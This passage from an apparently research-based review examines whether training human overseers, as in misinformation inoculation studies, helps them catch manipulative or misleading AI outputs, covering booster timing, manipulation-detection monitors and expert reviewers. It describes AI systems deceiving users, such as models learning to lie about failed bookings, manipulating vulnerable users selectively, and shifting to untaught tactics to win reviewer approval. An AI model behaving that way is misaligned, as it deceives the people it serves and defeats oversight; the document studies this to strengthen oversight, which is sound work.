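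PERIL tested its own videos against no video, and an unrelated video would have been a fairer comparison. It states that viewers did not simply call everything manipulative, but gives no figures. In the first study, people who watched no video improved from 43% to 63% over two later tests, so answering the questions may itself teach some of the skill.

One of PERIL's videos taught people to recognise collective blame, the practice of holding a whole group responsible for what some of its members do. Recognition was 87% among viewers and 66% among others, but the video also made the antisemitic claim it dealt with slightly more credible to viewers, and a retest confirmed this. An employer who measured only recognition would have missed this effect and considered the video a success.

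Some tactics are also harder to teach people to recognize than others. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) describes a test of videos about logical fallacies. Only the video about straw men (misrepresenting an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack) made people better at telling fallacious content from sound content. A video about moving the goalposts (changing the standard of proof once someone has met it) appeared to make people more distrustful of relevant content in general.

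### Tactics the training left out

Advocates of inoculation often claim that it protects people against more than the training covered. Komissarov cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found "umbrella protection" against arguments the treatment had not mentioned. But resisting a new argument against a belief one already wants to defend is different from noticing a new tactic in work one has no opinion about.

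Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, came closer to testing new tactics. They surveyed people who had chosen to play Bad News, the game in which players run a fake news operation. In one experiment, 1,216 players rated real misinformation 0.37 standard deviations less reliable after the game than before it. Nearly all of that misinformation used one of the game's six techniques. In a second experiment, 968 players rated false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the six, and the headlines' perceived accuracy fell by only 0.10 standard deviations.

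Even that small effect depended on the headlines. The researchers had two sets, A and B, each with four true and four false headlines. Half the players rated set A before the game and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. These are the average accuracy ratings of the false headlines on a seven-point scale:

| | Rated before playing | Rated after playing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
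| Set A | 2.66 | 2.41 | 0.20 |
| Set B | 2.36 | 2.40 | None |

Roozenbeek and colleagues suspect that differences between the headlines affected the results. The false headlines in set B looked less believable to begin with, which may have left less room for improvement, but four false headlines in each set are too few to be sure. The study also had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice.

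The experiment does not quite answer the overseer's question, because its false headlines used none of the taught techniques, whereas the billing agent might use a technique the overseer was not taught. A better experiment would teach people about one technique, such as conspiracy theories, and test them on another, such as impersonation. Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend such an experiment but did not run one.

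A course could instead try to cover almost every persuasion strategy. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the persuasion strategies into 13 groups, which covered more than 99.9% of the claims. They randomly assigned 749 Americans to five conditions, one of which had no briefing. The fullest briefing described all 13 groups, gave people practice on three claims with feedback, and added that using a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

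Participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on topics that people said were unfamiliar, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80, and hardly changed on familiar topics. Belief in true claims was the same whichever briefing people received.

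This result is better than most for Bad News, because people did not become more suspicious of true claims. It suggests that teaching many tactics might help an overseer with an unfamiliar program but do very little for one who already knows the billing code well. However, the estimate for unfamiliar topics is imprecise, and the average gain might be zero.

Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on language models, which matters because AI agents now do much code review. The full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points, a far bigger improvement than people showed. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of strategies without the reminder halved its gap on claims outside its knowledge, from 0.88 to 0.44, because its ratings of true claims fell. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96. People kept believing true claims without the reminder, but it is only one sentence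 long, so a course might as well include it.

### Noticing a tactic without a prompt

In most of these tests, people could tell from the question what to look for. The overseer of the billing fix is asked only whether to approve the change, and has to think unprompted about which manipulation tactics the description might use.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, ran five preregistered studies on a simulated platform where people could scroll, like and share as usual. The first, with no training, confirmed that emotional posts attracted attention and engagement much as they do on real platforms. In the other four, 3,832 people watched either the emotional-language video from the 2022 experiments or an unrelated one, partway through the feed. The researchers then recorded what people did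 with the remaining posts:

| Study | Posts in the feed after the video | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Real tweets | None |
| 4 | Invented posts using five manipulation techniques, plus neutral posts | None |
| 5 | Almost entirely invented posts that were either emotionally manipulative or neutral | Reduced by 0.16 standard deviations |

The null results with real tweets are not very damaging on their own. An emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative, so people who kept sharing such tweets may have been judging them correctly. Study 4 is more worrying, because it used the same clear examples of emotional manipulation that people had recognised in earlier experiments. Mixing in other kinds of manipulation was enough to remove the effect on sharing, and the data favoured no effect by about fifty to one. (Wang and colleagues did find weak signs that the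 video affected engagement with some of the other techniques.)

People may have forgotten the lesson among the distractions, or remembered it without thinking that it applied. Wang and colleagues did not ask participants to identify techniques, so the studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier simulation had better results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 British adults 30 real posts, half of them misinformation. Some participants first read a warning and a checklist that covered points such as the source's expertise, the post's purpose and the evidence for it. They liked misinformation about half as often as untrained participants, and legitimate posts 15% less often. The checklist made them more cautious overall, but it also seems to have improved their judgement.

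Participants in this simulation saw one post per screen and could not go back. They had all read beforehand that some posts might be misinformation. Code review is more like this than like scrolling, since overseers open one change at a time and know that it may be wrong. But a pull request also contains dozens of details unrelated to persuasion, which could crowd out a lesson on tactics as the unrelated posts did in study 4.

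Evidence from real platforms is inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, advertised the emotional-language video on Twitter, now X, and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. But only about 7.5% of the users they targeted could have seen an advertisement, so even a useful video would probably have shown no effect. The analysis also produced significant effects in opposite directions depending on how many hours the researchers counted, which is a good reason to distrust similar studies that report only one time window.

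In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, inoculated people believed misinformation less, but their intention to share it did not fall significantly. The lack of effect on sharing might not matter much for overseers, because people share posts for reasons other than believing them, while an overseer who stops believing that a fix works has little reason to approve it.

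The chatbot experiment in *AI Watchdog* may be a better guide. Even people who had been briefed flagged few of the manipulative messages. In Guo's experiment, people with the full briefing mentioned a taught strategy in 4.1% of their explanations for rating false claims, compared with 1.3% for people with no briefing. They may have used the strategies more often than they mentioned them, but they clearly weren't thinking mainly about the lesson.

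A simple remedy is to build a reminder into the task. The review form could show the question "Which cases do these tests leave out?" before the overseer can approve a change, so the overseer wouldn't need to remember the course at the right moment. The form would then be part of the treatment, so an employer should also test it on untrained overseers to see whether it works just as well without the course.

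### From news posts to AI work

Guo's claims were the closest to AI outputs because a language model wrote the false ones. But they were short claims about public events, and participants rated how believable they were. An overseer reviewing the billing change, by contrast, can run the program, read the surrounding code and ask the agent questions.

These differences could help or hurt. Because overseers can check, a vague suspicion can lead to a useful test. However, someone who has learned to associate manipulation with outrage and conspiracy theories may not suspect it in a statement like "All twelve tests pass." Bad News and the videos mostly taught tactics with obvious signs, and Costello's experiments with conspiracy theories showed how well a model can mislead people with accurate statements.

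The easiest way to avoid relying on this kind of transfer is to train overseers with real AI outputs, including some that are correct, so that they practise on the kind of work they will judge. Their skills would still have to carry over a smaller gap, say from one agent's code to another's, or from code to contracts.

To test whether protection carries over from news posts to code review, a researcher could randomly assign overseers to learn the same tactics from news posts, from pull requests or not at all. All three groups would then review the same mix of sound and faulty pull requests. If the group trained on news posts caught no more faults than the untrained group, while the group trained on pull requests caught more, the existing videos and games would be of little use for code review.

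### Narrow and broad training

Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, advise that messages about a specific false claim are likely to protect people more deeply on that topic, while messages about a technique work across more topics. Narrow training did well in McGuire's 1961 experiment, where refutation alone protected students best against the arguments they had seen refuted. Refutation protected less consistently against new arguments: McGuire found no protection when the attack came immediately after the training, but two earlier experiments with a delay of days found some.

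The trade-off is reasonable to expect but has hardly been measured, because few experiments compare the two kinds of training directly. *Apprehensive or Motivational Threat?* (Amazeen, Krishna and Su, 2026) compared technique-based warnings with mainly fact-based ones among 1,150 Americans. Apprehension was important to resistance with both types of message, while motivation to defend one's view had no influence. This fits poorly with accounts of inoculation that treat threat as motivation more than fear, but it does not show which type of message an employer should choose.

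An overseer's choice between narrow and broad training depends on how concentrated the agent's mistakes are. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60 of every 100 wrong outputs. Suppose 10 of those 100 involve refunds. Narrow training that raised the catch rate for refund errors from 60% to 90% would help the reviewer catch three more errors, the same gain as broad training that raised the catch rate for all errors from 60% to 63%. If 30 of the 100 involved refunds, the same narrow training would help the reviewer catch nine more and would clearly be the better choice.

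Narrow training also teaches overseers a specific check to run, the refund test. But the next version of the agent may handle refunds perfectly and get tax wrong.

### If models adapt to trained reviewers

Broad training can also go out of date, and the training itself might be the cause, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. If reviewers learn to reject certain tactics, and developers reward the next model for winning the reviewers' approval, outputs that use those tactics will earn less reward, while other tactics that still win approval will earn as much as before. Over time, the remaining tactics will be the ones the training didn't cover.

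Suppose reviewers take a course on flattery, and approve wrong outputs at these invented rates:

| Wrong output | Approved before the course | Approved after the course |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 30% | 30% |
| Flattery | 50% | 25% |
| Selective true facts | 45% | 45% |

Before the course, training on reviewers' approval pushes the model towards flattery, and reviewers approve half of its wrong outputs. Just after the course, they approve only a quarter. Developers then train a new model on the reviewers' new verdicts. It shifts to presenting true facts selectively, and reviewers approve 45% of its wrong outputs. An employer who tested reviewers on the last day of the course would have measured a large improvement, most of which later disappeared. It would also be harder to teach reviewers to spot the new tactic, because it has no visible marker.

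The nearest evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The researchers then had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

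Williams and colleagues also found that models learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. If a coding agent could tell which reviewers had taken the course, it might stop using a tactic on them but keep using it on their colleagues. This is speculative, since the simulated users' backgrounds clearly hinted at who was gullible.

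*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations, adds weaker support. DeepSeek-V3.2's mix of manipulation strategies changed substantially when researchers gave it different instructions, and pressure to achieve a goal may have shifted it from open manipulation towards more covert emotional control. However, the experiment varied the model's instructions, not its training, and did not involve trained reviewers.

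The argument may not hold everywhere. The company that reviews the billing fix may never send its verdicts to the agent's developer. The remaining tactics may also be much weaker than the ones reviewers learned to reject. Most importantly, a model can win approval by doing the work correctly, as happened when Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the full stories and a newer model. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that the model cannot yet do well and that reviewers cannot easily check.

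A direct test would start with several copies of one model and a list of, say, eight tactics. Some reviewers would learn to reject four of these, chosen at random, and others would learn none. The researchers would train each copy on one group's verdicts for several rounds. After each round, they would count the tactics in each copy's wrong outputs and how many of those outputs the same reviewers approved.

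If the argument is right, the four taught tactics should become rarer, the other four should become more common, and approval of wrong outputs should fall at first and then climb back. If approval stays low, the argument is wrong, at least for that model and task. Williams and colleagues' method of simulating users would allow a cheap first test before anyone pays human reviewers for several rounds of work.

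## How long the protection lasts

If an overseer takes a course in March, much of the lesson may have faded by the time they review a billing fix in May. The experiments with chatbots provide little evidence of how long protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand, for example, did not follow up with their participants to see whether the effect of their 57-word warning lasted. Better evidence comes from research on misinformation, in which psychologists have followed members of the public for about a month. In those experiments, a page of text lost about half its effect in eight days, and a game lost about two-thirds of its effect in nine days.

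### Text, game and video after a month

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five experiments with 11,759 Americans. Study 1 tested a page of text about climate change, Study 2 tested the game Bad News, and Studies 3 to 5 tested a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants also received a booster, a later repetition or reminder, eight or nine days after the first treatment. The table shows how far inoculated people outperformed people who had received no inoculation, in standard deviations:

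| Treatment | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Study 1) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game (Study 2) | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (Study 5) | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

In Study 1, 1,825 people estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. They then read the debunked petition from the 2017 experiment, which suggests that scientists disagree, and estimated again. Among people tested on the first day, the average estimate fell from 84% to 80% without inoculation and rose from 85% to 92% with it. A month later, inoculated people still gave estimates about 5 points higher than the others. People who had reread the inoculation message after eight days gave estimates about 9 points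 higher, though the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant.

This is the most durable result of the five experiments. But as in 2017, the message had given people the correct figure, 97%, which makes the task very unlike code review.

Players of the game at first rated misleading posts as less reliable, but most of this effect had gone after nine days. A five-minute booster version of the game did not produce a significant effect at the end of the month. The experiment averaged 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The interval for the effect after nine days ran from roughly zero to 0.50, so players may still have had some useful protection.

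Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's protection lasted longer because the text dealt with one specific claim, which is easier to remember and recognise later. They cite an experiment by Basol and colleagues in which a text and a game both taught techniques, and the text's protection faded faster. If they are right, the protection from a page of text about persuasive tactics in code review, a broader subject, might fade much sooner.

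### How fast the effect fades

The text effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in eight days, a loss of 48%. Over the next 21 days it fell only to 0.281, which is 38% of the original effect. If it had a constant half-life, as a radioactive substance does, the effect after *t* days would be:

0.739 × (0.384 / 0.739)^(*t*/8)

This gives a half-life of about eight and a half days and an effect of only 0.07 after 29 days, a quarter of what the researchers found. Maertens and colleagues call the decay exponential, which would normally mean a constant half-life, but they also compare it to a forgetting curve, on which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. A forgetting curve fits the three figures better.

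However, three data points are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The effect after eight days could plausibly have been as high as 0.50. With a constant half-life, it would then have fallen to 0.18 after 29 days, which is within the interval for the last measurement (0.09 to 0.47). The early loss is fairly clear, but it is less certain that the loss then slowed.

In the earlier worked example, better discernment raised the number of errors the reviewer caught from 60 in 100 to 75. If that gain faded like the text effect, the reviewer would catch about 68 after eight days and 66 after a month. If it faded with a constant half-life, the reviewer would catch about 62 after a month, losing most of the benefit.

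In Studies 1 and 2, the effect of training was strongest on the first day, which also counts against the idea that resistance grows in the days after training. McGuire had guessed that people need time to build their own defences, and some later researchers expected the effect to increase at first.

### Why the video results seem to disagree

Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks without a booster. But in Study 5, people who had watched a 30-second video once were still better at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones after 29 days, by 0.23 standard deviations, or 78% of the original effect.

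The likely explanation is that the first test in Study 5 worked as a booster by giving people a chance to use the lesson while they still remembered it. In Study 3, each participant rated posts only once, either straight after the video or two weeks later. In Study 5, everyone rated ten posts straight after the video and rated posts again a month later. People who had watched an unrelated video also took both tests, so familiarity with the test cannot by itself explain the inoculated group's advantage.

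This explanation relies on comparing separate experiments whose participants differed. Their average age was 46 in Study 3 and 53 in Study 5, and 60% of those who started Study 5 did not complete it on schedule. People who return for three sessions may also remember more than most. A direct experiment would randomly assign some people to take the first test and others to skip it.

### Memory and motivation

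McGuire's theory relies on the motivation that a warning creates. Maertens and colleagues propose a memory-motivation model, in which motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, and what they remember largely determines how long the protection lasts. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a 2022 Cambridge thesis, contains an earlier version of the model.

To separate the two influences, the researchers made different booster videos for Study 5. One group watched the original video again. Another watched a threat video, with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but no explanation of how the manipulation works. A third watched a memory video, which repeated the explanation without the warning or the music. The table compares them, again in standard deviations:

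| Second video, after nine days | Gain on a memory test, compared with no booster | Ability to spot manipulative posts after 29 days, compared with no inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video (no booster) | – | 0.23 |
| Threat video | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Memory video | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The memory video did best by a wide margin, while the threat video was barely better than no booster. The memory video's advantage over no booster is about three times the standard error implied by the published figures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

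But the threat video also barely raised people's motivation (by 0.02 standard deviations), so the experiment could not show whether greater motivation would have prolonged the effect. In the *Peer Review File* for the paper, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubts that this booster would have worked. He argues that people who feel threatened still need some content to think through, and that the video gave them none. The researchers accepted this point and added it to the paper.

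The second row from the bottom is harder to explain with the model. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory video did, but people who rewatched it were hardly any better at spotting manipulation than those who had no booster. In the text and game experiments, boosters likewise raised memory scores by 0.74 and 0.54 standard deviations compared with a single treatment, but did not significantly increase resistance.

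One possible reason is that the memory tests mostly measured recall of what the treatment had contained. One question in the video experiments, for example, was which example the video had used. An overseer could remember every example from a course and still fail to apply the lesson to a description of a rounding fix. In the statistical analyses, better memory was associated with better resistance in all three formats, but people who remember a video well may also have paid more attention to it or already been better at this kind of task.

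The practical advice is better supported than the theory, because the researchers assigned the boosters at random. A reminder should explain something. "The agent wrote these twelve tests itself, so look for cases they leave out" is better than "Stay alert, because AI can manipulate you."

Study 5 showed a lasting improvement only in people's ability to recognise manipulative wording, which the researchers labelled "manipulativeness discernment" in the published paper at a reviewer's request. The experiment did not test whether people also got better at judging whether claims were true or false.

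### Election rumours, one week later

Two large experiments on election rumours did measure belief in false claims, both immediately and later. In the first, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote articles refuting five common rumours about American elections, such as claims about voter fraud or hacked results. 4,293 registered voters read either one of these articles or an AI-written article about returning to the office, and then all of them read a persuasive article in favour of the rumour.

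On a ten-point scale, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about office work, but went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the refutation. The difference was smaller after a week but still significant. People also became more confident in accurate facts about elections, which suggests that they had not just become suspicious of everything.

The second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), used a new sample of 5,432 voters recruited shortly before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers surveyed 4,385 of them again one to three weeks later, after the result. Most talked to a chatbot that presented the refutations, and about a tenth read them as articles. The comparison group received AI-written material on other election topics.

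| | Effect at once | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effect on the refuted rumours was modest, about a third of a point on a ten-point scale, and about 60% of it remained at the follow-up. The effect on the other topic was larger and hardly faded. This is encouraging, but the two topics were voter fraud and errors in voter rolls, and facts about how officials run elections would help people doubt rumours about either.

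In both experiments, the increase in general confidence seems to have faded sooner than the change in beliefs about particular rumours. Linegar and colleagues point out that people trust an election more when their side wins, and that this shift among Republicans was much larger than the effect of the training. But in the first experiment, the gain in confidence had also disappeared after a week, before anyone had voted in the general election.

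Overseers may likewise remember a specific warning, such as "this agent's tests often leave out refunds", for longer than a general intention to be careful, although nobody has compared the two. In the first experiment, articles written entirely by the model worked about as well as those that humans had helped to refine, so producing such reminders may take little human work. An employer could have a model draft a new refresher each month from the agent's recent mistakes and have a developer check that the explanation is correct.

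### A booster schedule for overseers

If overseers forget as fast as the text and game participants did, the first booster should come within about a week of the course. Most of the loss happens early, so a refresher at the end of the quarter would mostly reteach the lesson. Later boosters could be further apart, perhaps after a month and then every few months, if forgetting slows with each repetition.

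The evidence for inoculation covers only the three weeks after a single booster. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objects to calling a month "long-term", since no one would say this of a vaccine. The researchers reply that in memory research the term applies to anything longer than a few seconds. They also predict that the effects would last for many months with more than five boosters, but none of the five experiments gave anyone more than one.

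Short quizzes may be the easiest boosters to fit into a working week. After a course on code review, an employer could send overseers an agent's short descriptions of four or five code changes, some sound and some faulty, and ask what each description leaves out. Study 5 suggests that using the lesson like this helps people retain it. In the PERIL studies, even people who had watched no video improved when researchers tested them repeatedly.

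But quizzes make it harder to measure how long the course's own effect lasts. An employer who tests the same twenty overseers after a day, a week and a month will see the combined effect of the course and the tests, and may conclude that the course alone protects them for a month. Studies 1 and 3 avoided this problem by testing different people at each point. An employer could do the same by randomly assigning seven overseers to the first test, another seven to the second and the remaining six to the third. With so few people the results would be very rough, so several employers would need to pool theirs.

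Neither these experiments nor the chatbot experiments tracked people who review AI outputs over the weeks after their training, so the curves for text, games and videos are only a first guess at how long overseers would stay protected. Overseers might forget more slowly than someone who watches one video, because they have a reason to use the lesson every day. But they might also see so many good changes with flattering descriptions that they stop noticing the flattery.

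### Getting used to warnings

*AI Watchdog* cites computer security research which found that people stop paying attention to warnings they see often, and that varying a warning's appearance slows this habituation. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded security messages much less when the messages appeared at a quieter moment than when they interrupted another task.

A reviewer who opens thirty AI-written changes a day would see a standing notice, such as "AI-generated code may contain errors", 150 times in a working week. By the end of the first week, the notice would probably have little effect. The reviewer may still remember the notice, so this problem is different from forgetting, and showing the notice more often would make it worse.

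Boosters therefore need to come before overseers forget the lesson, but not so often or in such a uniform way that overseers get used to them and stop reading. A reminder with a new example, shown before the day's first review, seems a sensible compromise. This timing also avoids interrupting a reviewer who is working through a discount calculation.

### Alerts at the moment of persuasion

Another approach is to monitor the AI's output and alert people when a tactic appears, so they don't have to remember anything. *AI Watchdog* tested dismissable warnings of this kind, which cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. Each warning named the suspected tactic and included a question based on the conversation so far.

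Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report a larger effect. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot would nudge them towards risky decisions. It could use any of 17 manipulative tactics and changed tactics during the conversation.

About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve. They could also view a summary of the whole conversation in the corner of the screen.

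Participants rated a belief related to their topic on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, and those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants with DISARM also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and its advice as more biased.

Many people using DISARM resisted the chatbot without showing it. Smith and colleagues classified their 1,927 messages and found no pushback in about 40%. Only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who pushed back less tended to change their beliefs more, but this may be because those who were easier to persuade had less reason to object.

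The 78% figure is weak evidence of how DISARM would perform in real review work. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the interface also makes people less likely to accept good advice. The experiment also tested all the features together, and the opening notice may have produced much of the effect, because Orchinik and Rand's short warning halved persuasion without any tags.

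DISARM also had information that a real monitor would lack, because the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read that plan. When two members of Smith's team tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance (0.01 to 0.11).

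The monitor in *AI Watchdog* worked from the text and did much better, matching the planned manipulation about 80% of the time. But its task was easier because the chatbot had instructions to produce conspicuous examples of five tactics, such as hollow praise or a claim to remember the smell of bread in Paris. Human coders also agreed well on which messages contained these tactics.

Even a monitor this good would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Among people who saw the dismissable alerts, it detected about 87% of the planned manipulation and also raised an alert on about 23% of the other messages. More than a third of the chatbot's messages were meant to be manipulative, so most alerts were correct. If only one message in twenty were manipulative, the same monitor would be wrong about five times out of six:

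| In 1,000 messages | Manipulative (50) | Not manipulative (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 44 | About 215 |
| No alert | About 6 | About 735 |

People who see so many false alarms would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts. Alerts remove the need to remember a lesson, but they work only if people keep paying attention to them, and habituation could make them less effective over time, just as forgetting does with a course. Both experiments lasted a single session of about half an hour, too short to show this. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In their early interviews, some people thought repeated warnings could become a burden, and few used a panel that was always on screen, so the researchers kept only one compulsory notice and made the explanations optional.

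A monitor also has to read every message. *AI Watchdog* cites a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive, and argues that the monitor should run on the user's device, though in the paper's experiment it ran on a server. A company would have a similar concern about sending unreleased code or a confidential contract to an outside monitoring service.

An alert based on wording would also miss the billing agent's true but misleading statement about its twelve tests. A program that checks the code itself could report, for example, that no test runs the refund calculation. This alert would not depend on the overseer remembering a course or on a monitor recognising manipulation, and the overseer could confirm it by running one refund.

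## Whether expertise protects reviewers

The sixth assumption is that inoculation works on experts. This could be wrong if experts already catch bad outputs so well that training adds nothing, or if they are so sure of their own judgement that they ignore the training. The best evidence comes from medicine, where experienced doctors generally resist wrong AI advice better than beginners do, but in some experiments still followed it about half the time.

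Three kinds of expertise could help someone review the billing fix. One developer wrote the refund code. Another has spent a year correcting this agent's work and knows it tends to test only easy cases. A third used to write advertising and notices flattery at once.

Knowing the subject should add the most to inoculation, because McGuire's method needs people to argue back. The developer who wrote the refund code reads that the program now rounds only the total, remembers that refunds work line by line, and so can argue back. A newcomer who had taken the same course would know that fluent arguments can be wrong, but not what was wrong with this one. This advantage depends on the reviewer knowing something the model does not, which is how Recchia and colleagues explain why people and models did well together.

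Reviewers who know how the agent fails know where to look, as they would after a good issue-based warning. Expertise in persuasion overlaps with what a technique-based course teaches, so the former advertising writer would probably learn the least from one, and would still have to find out whether refunds work.

Expertise can also make people careless. The person who wrote the refund code may be so confident of noticing a mistake that they don't run a test. The colleague who knows the agent's old mistakes may miss new ones, and the advertising writer may assume a plainly worded description is honest. Time pressure affects all three. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on automation, found that people monitor machines less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Senior engineers often review code between other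 tasks.

### Beginners, doctors and specialists

People who know little about a subject can be easy to mislead. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital training to three groups. All of them answered 25 exam questions. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw plausible but wrong AI explanations.

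Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that the students scored 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Exam questions of this kind usually offer about five options, so students without explanations did little better than guessing. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale.

In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option that the explanation supported, so students followed the misleading explanations most of the time. Correct explanations hardly helped, which is odd because anyone who followed them should have answered correctly. Perhaps they pointed less clearly to one option. The trial is good evidence that wrong explanations mislead beginners, but weaker evidence that correct ones don't help them.

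It also tested students working alone on exam questions. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that study with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who used AI more went on to report better AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking, but the students rated themselves.

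Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on images of skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI explanation in plain language raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when they received bad advice. Medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

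The comparison with students is more useful, because the laypeople had a different task. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the diseases a patient might have. Zewe also reports that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most.

Xu's explanation is that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasoning against it, while laypeople use the reasoning to form an opinion. This puts physicians in much the same position as McGuire's students, who had a belief to defend. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it more, which is some support for having overseers work out their own fix before they open the agent's.

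Radiologists in a smaller experiment resisted wrong advice much less well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

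| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when it was wrong. An employer who tested overseers only on an agent's good work therefore couldn't tell which of them would catch its mistakes.

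Even so, the most experienced group lost 37 percentage points, while Xu's physicians lost almost nothing. The ten correct suggestions at the start may explain part of the difference. The task may matter too, because mammograms are rated on a scale, and a radiologist can easily move a rating one step without feeling that they have changed their mind. The percentages are also rough, because the 27 radiologists were split into three groups.

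### When a wrong answer comes with evidence

Experts know to check the evidence, so they may accept a wrong answer that seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. Nearly all had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with citations to sources such as textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, and could change their own.

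Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and gave up 23 answers that had been right. What they did when they disagreed with the AI depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
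| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

These physicians had all recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, a practice that Xu's results support. When a citation seemed to back a wrong answer, they still abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

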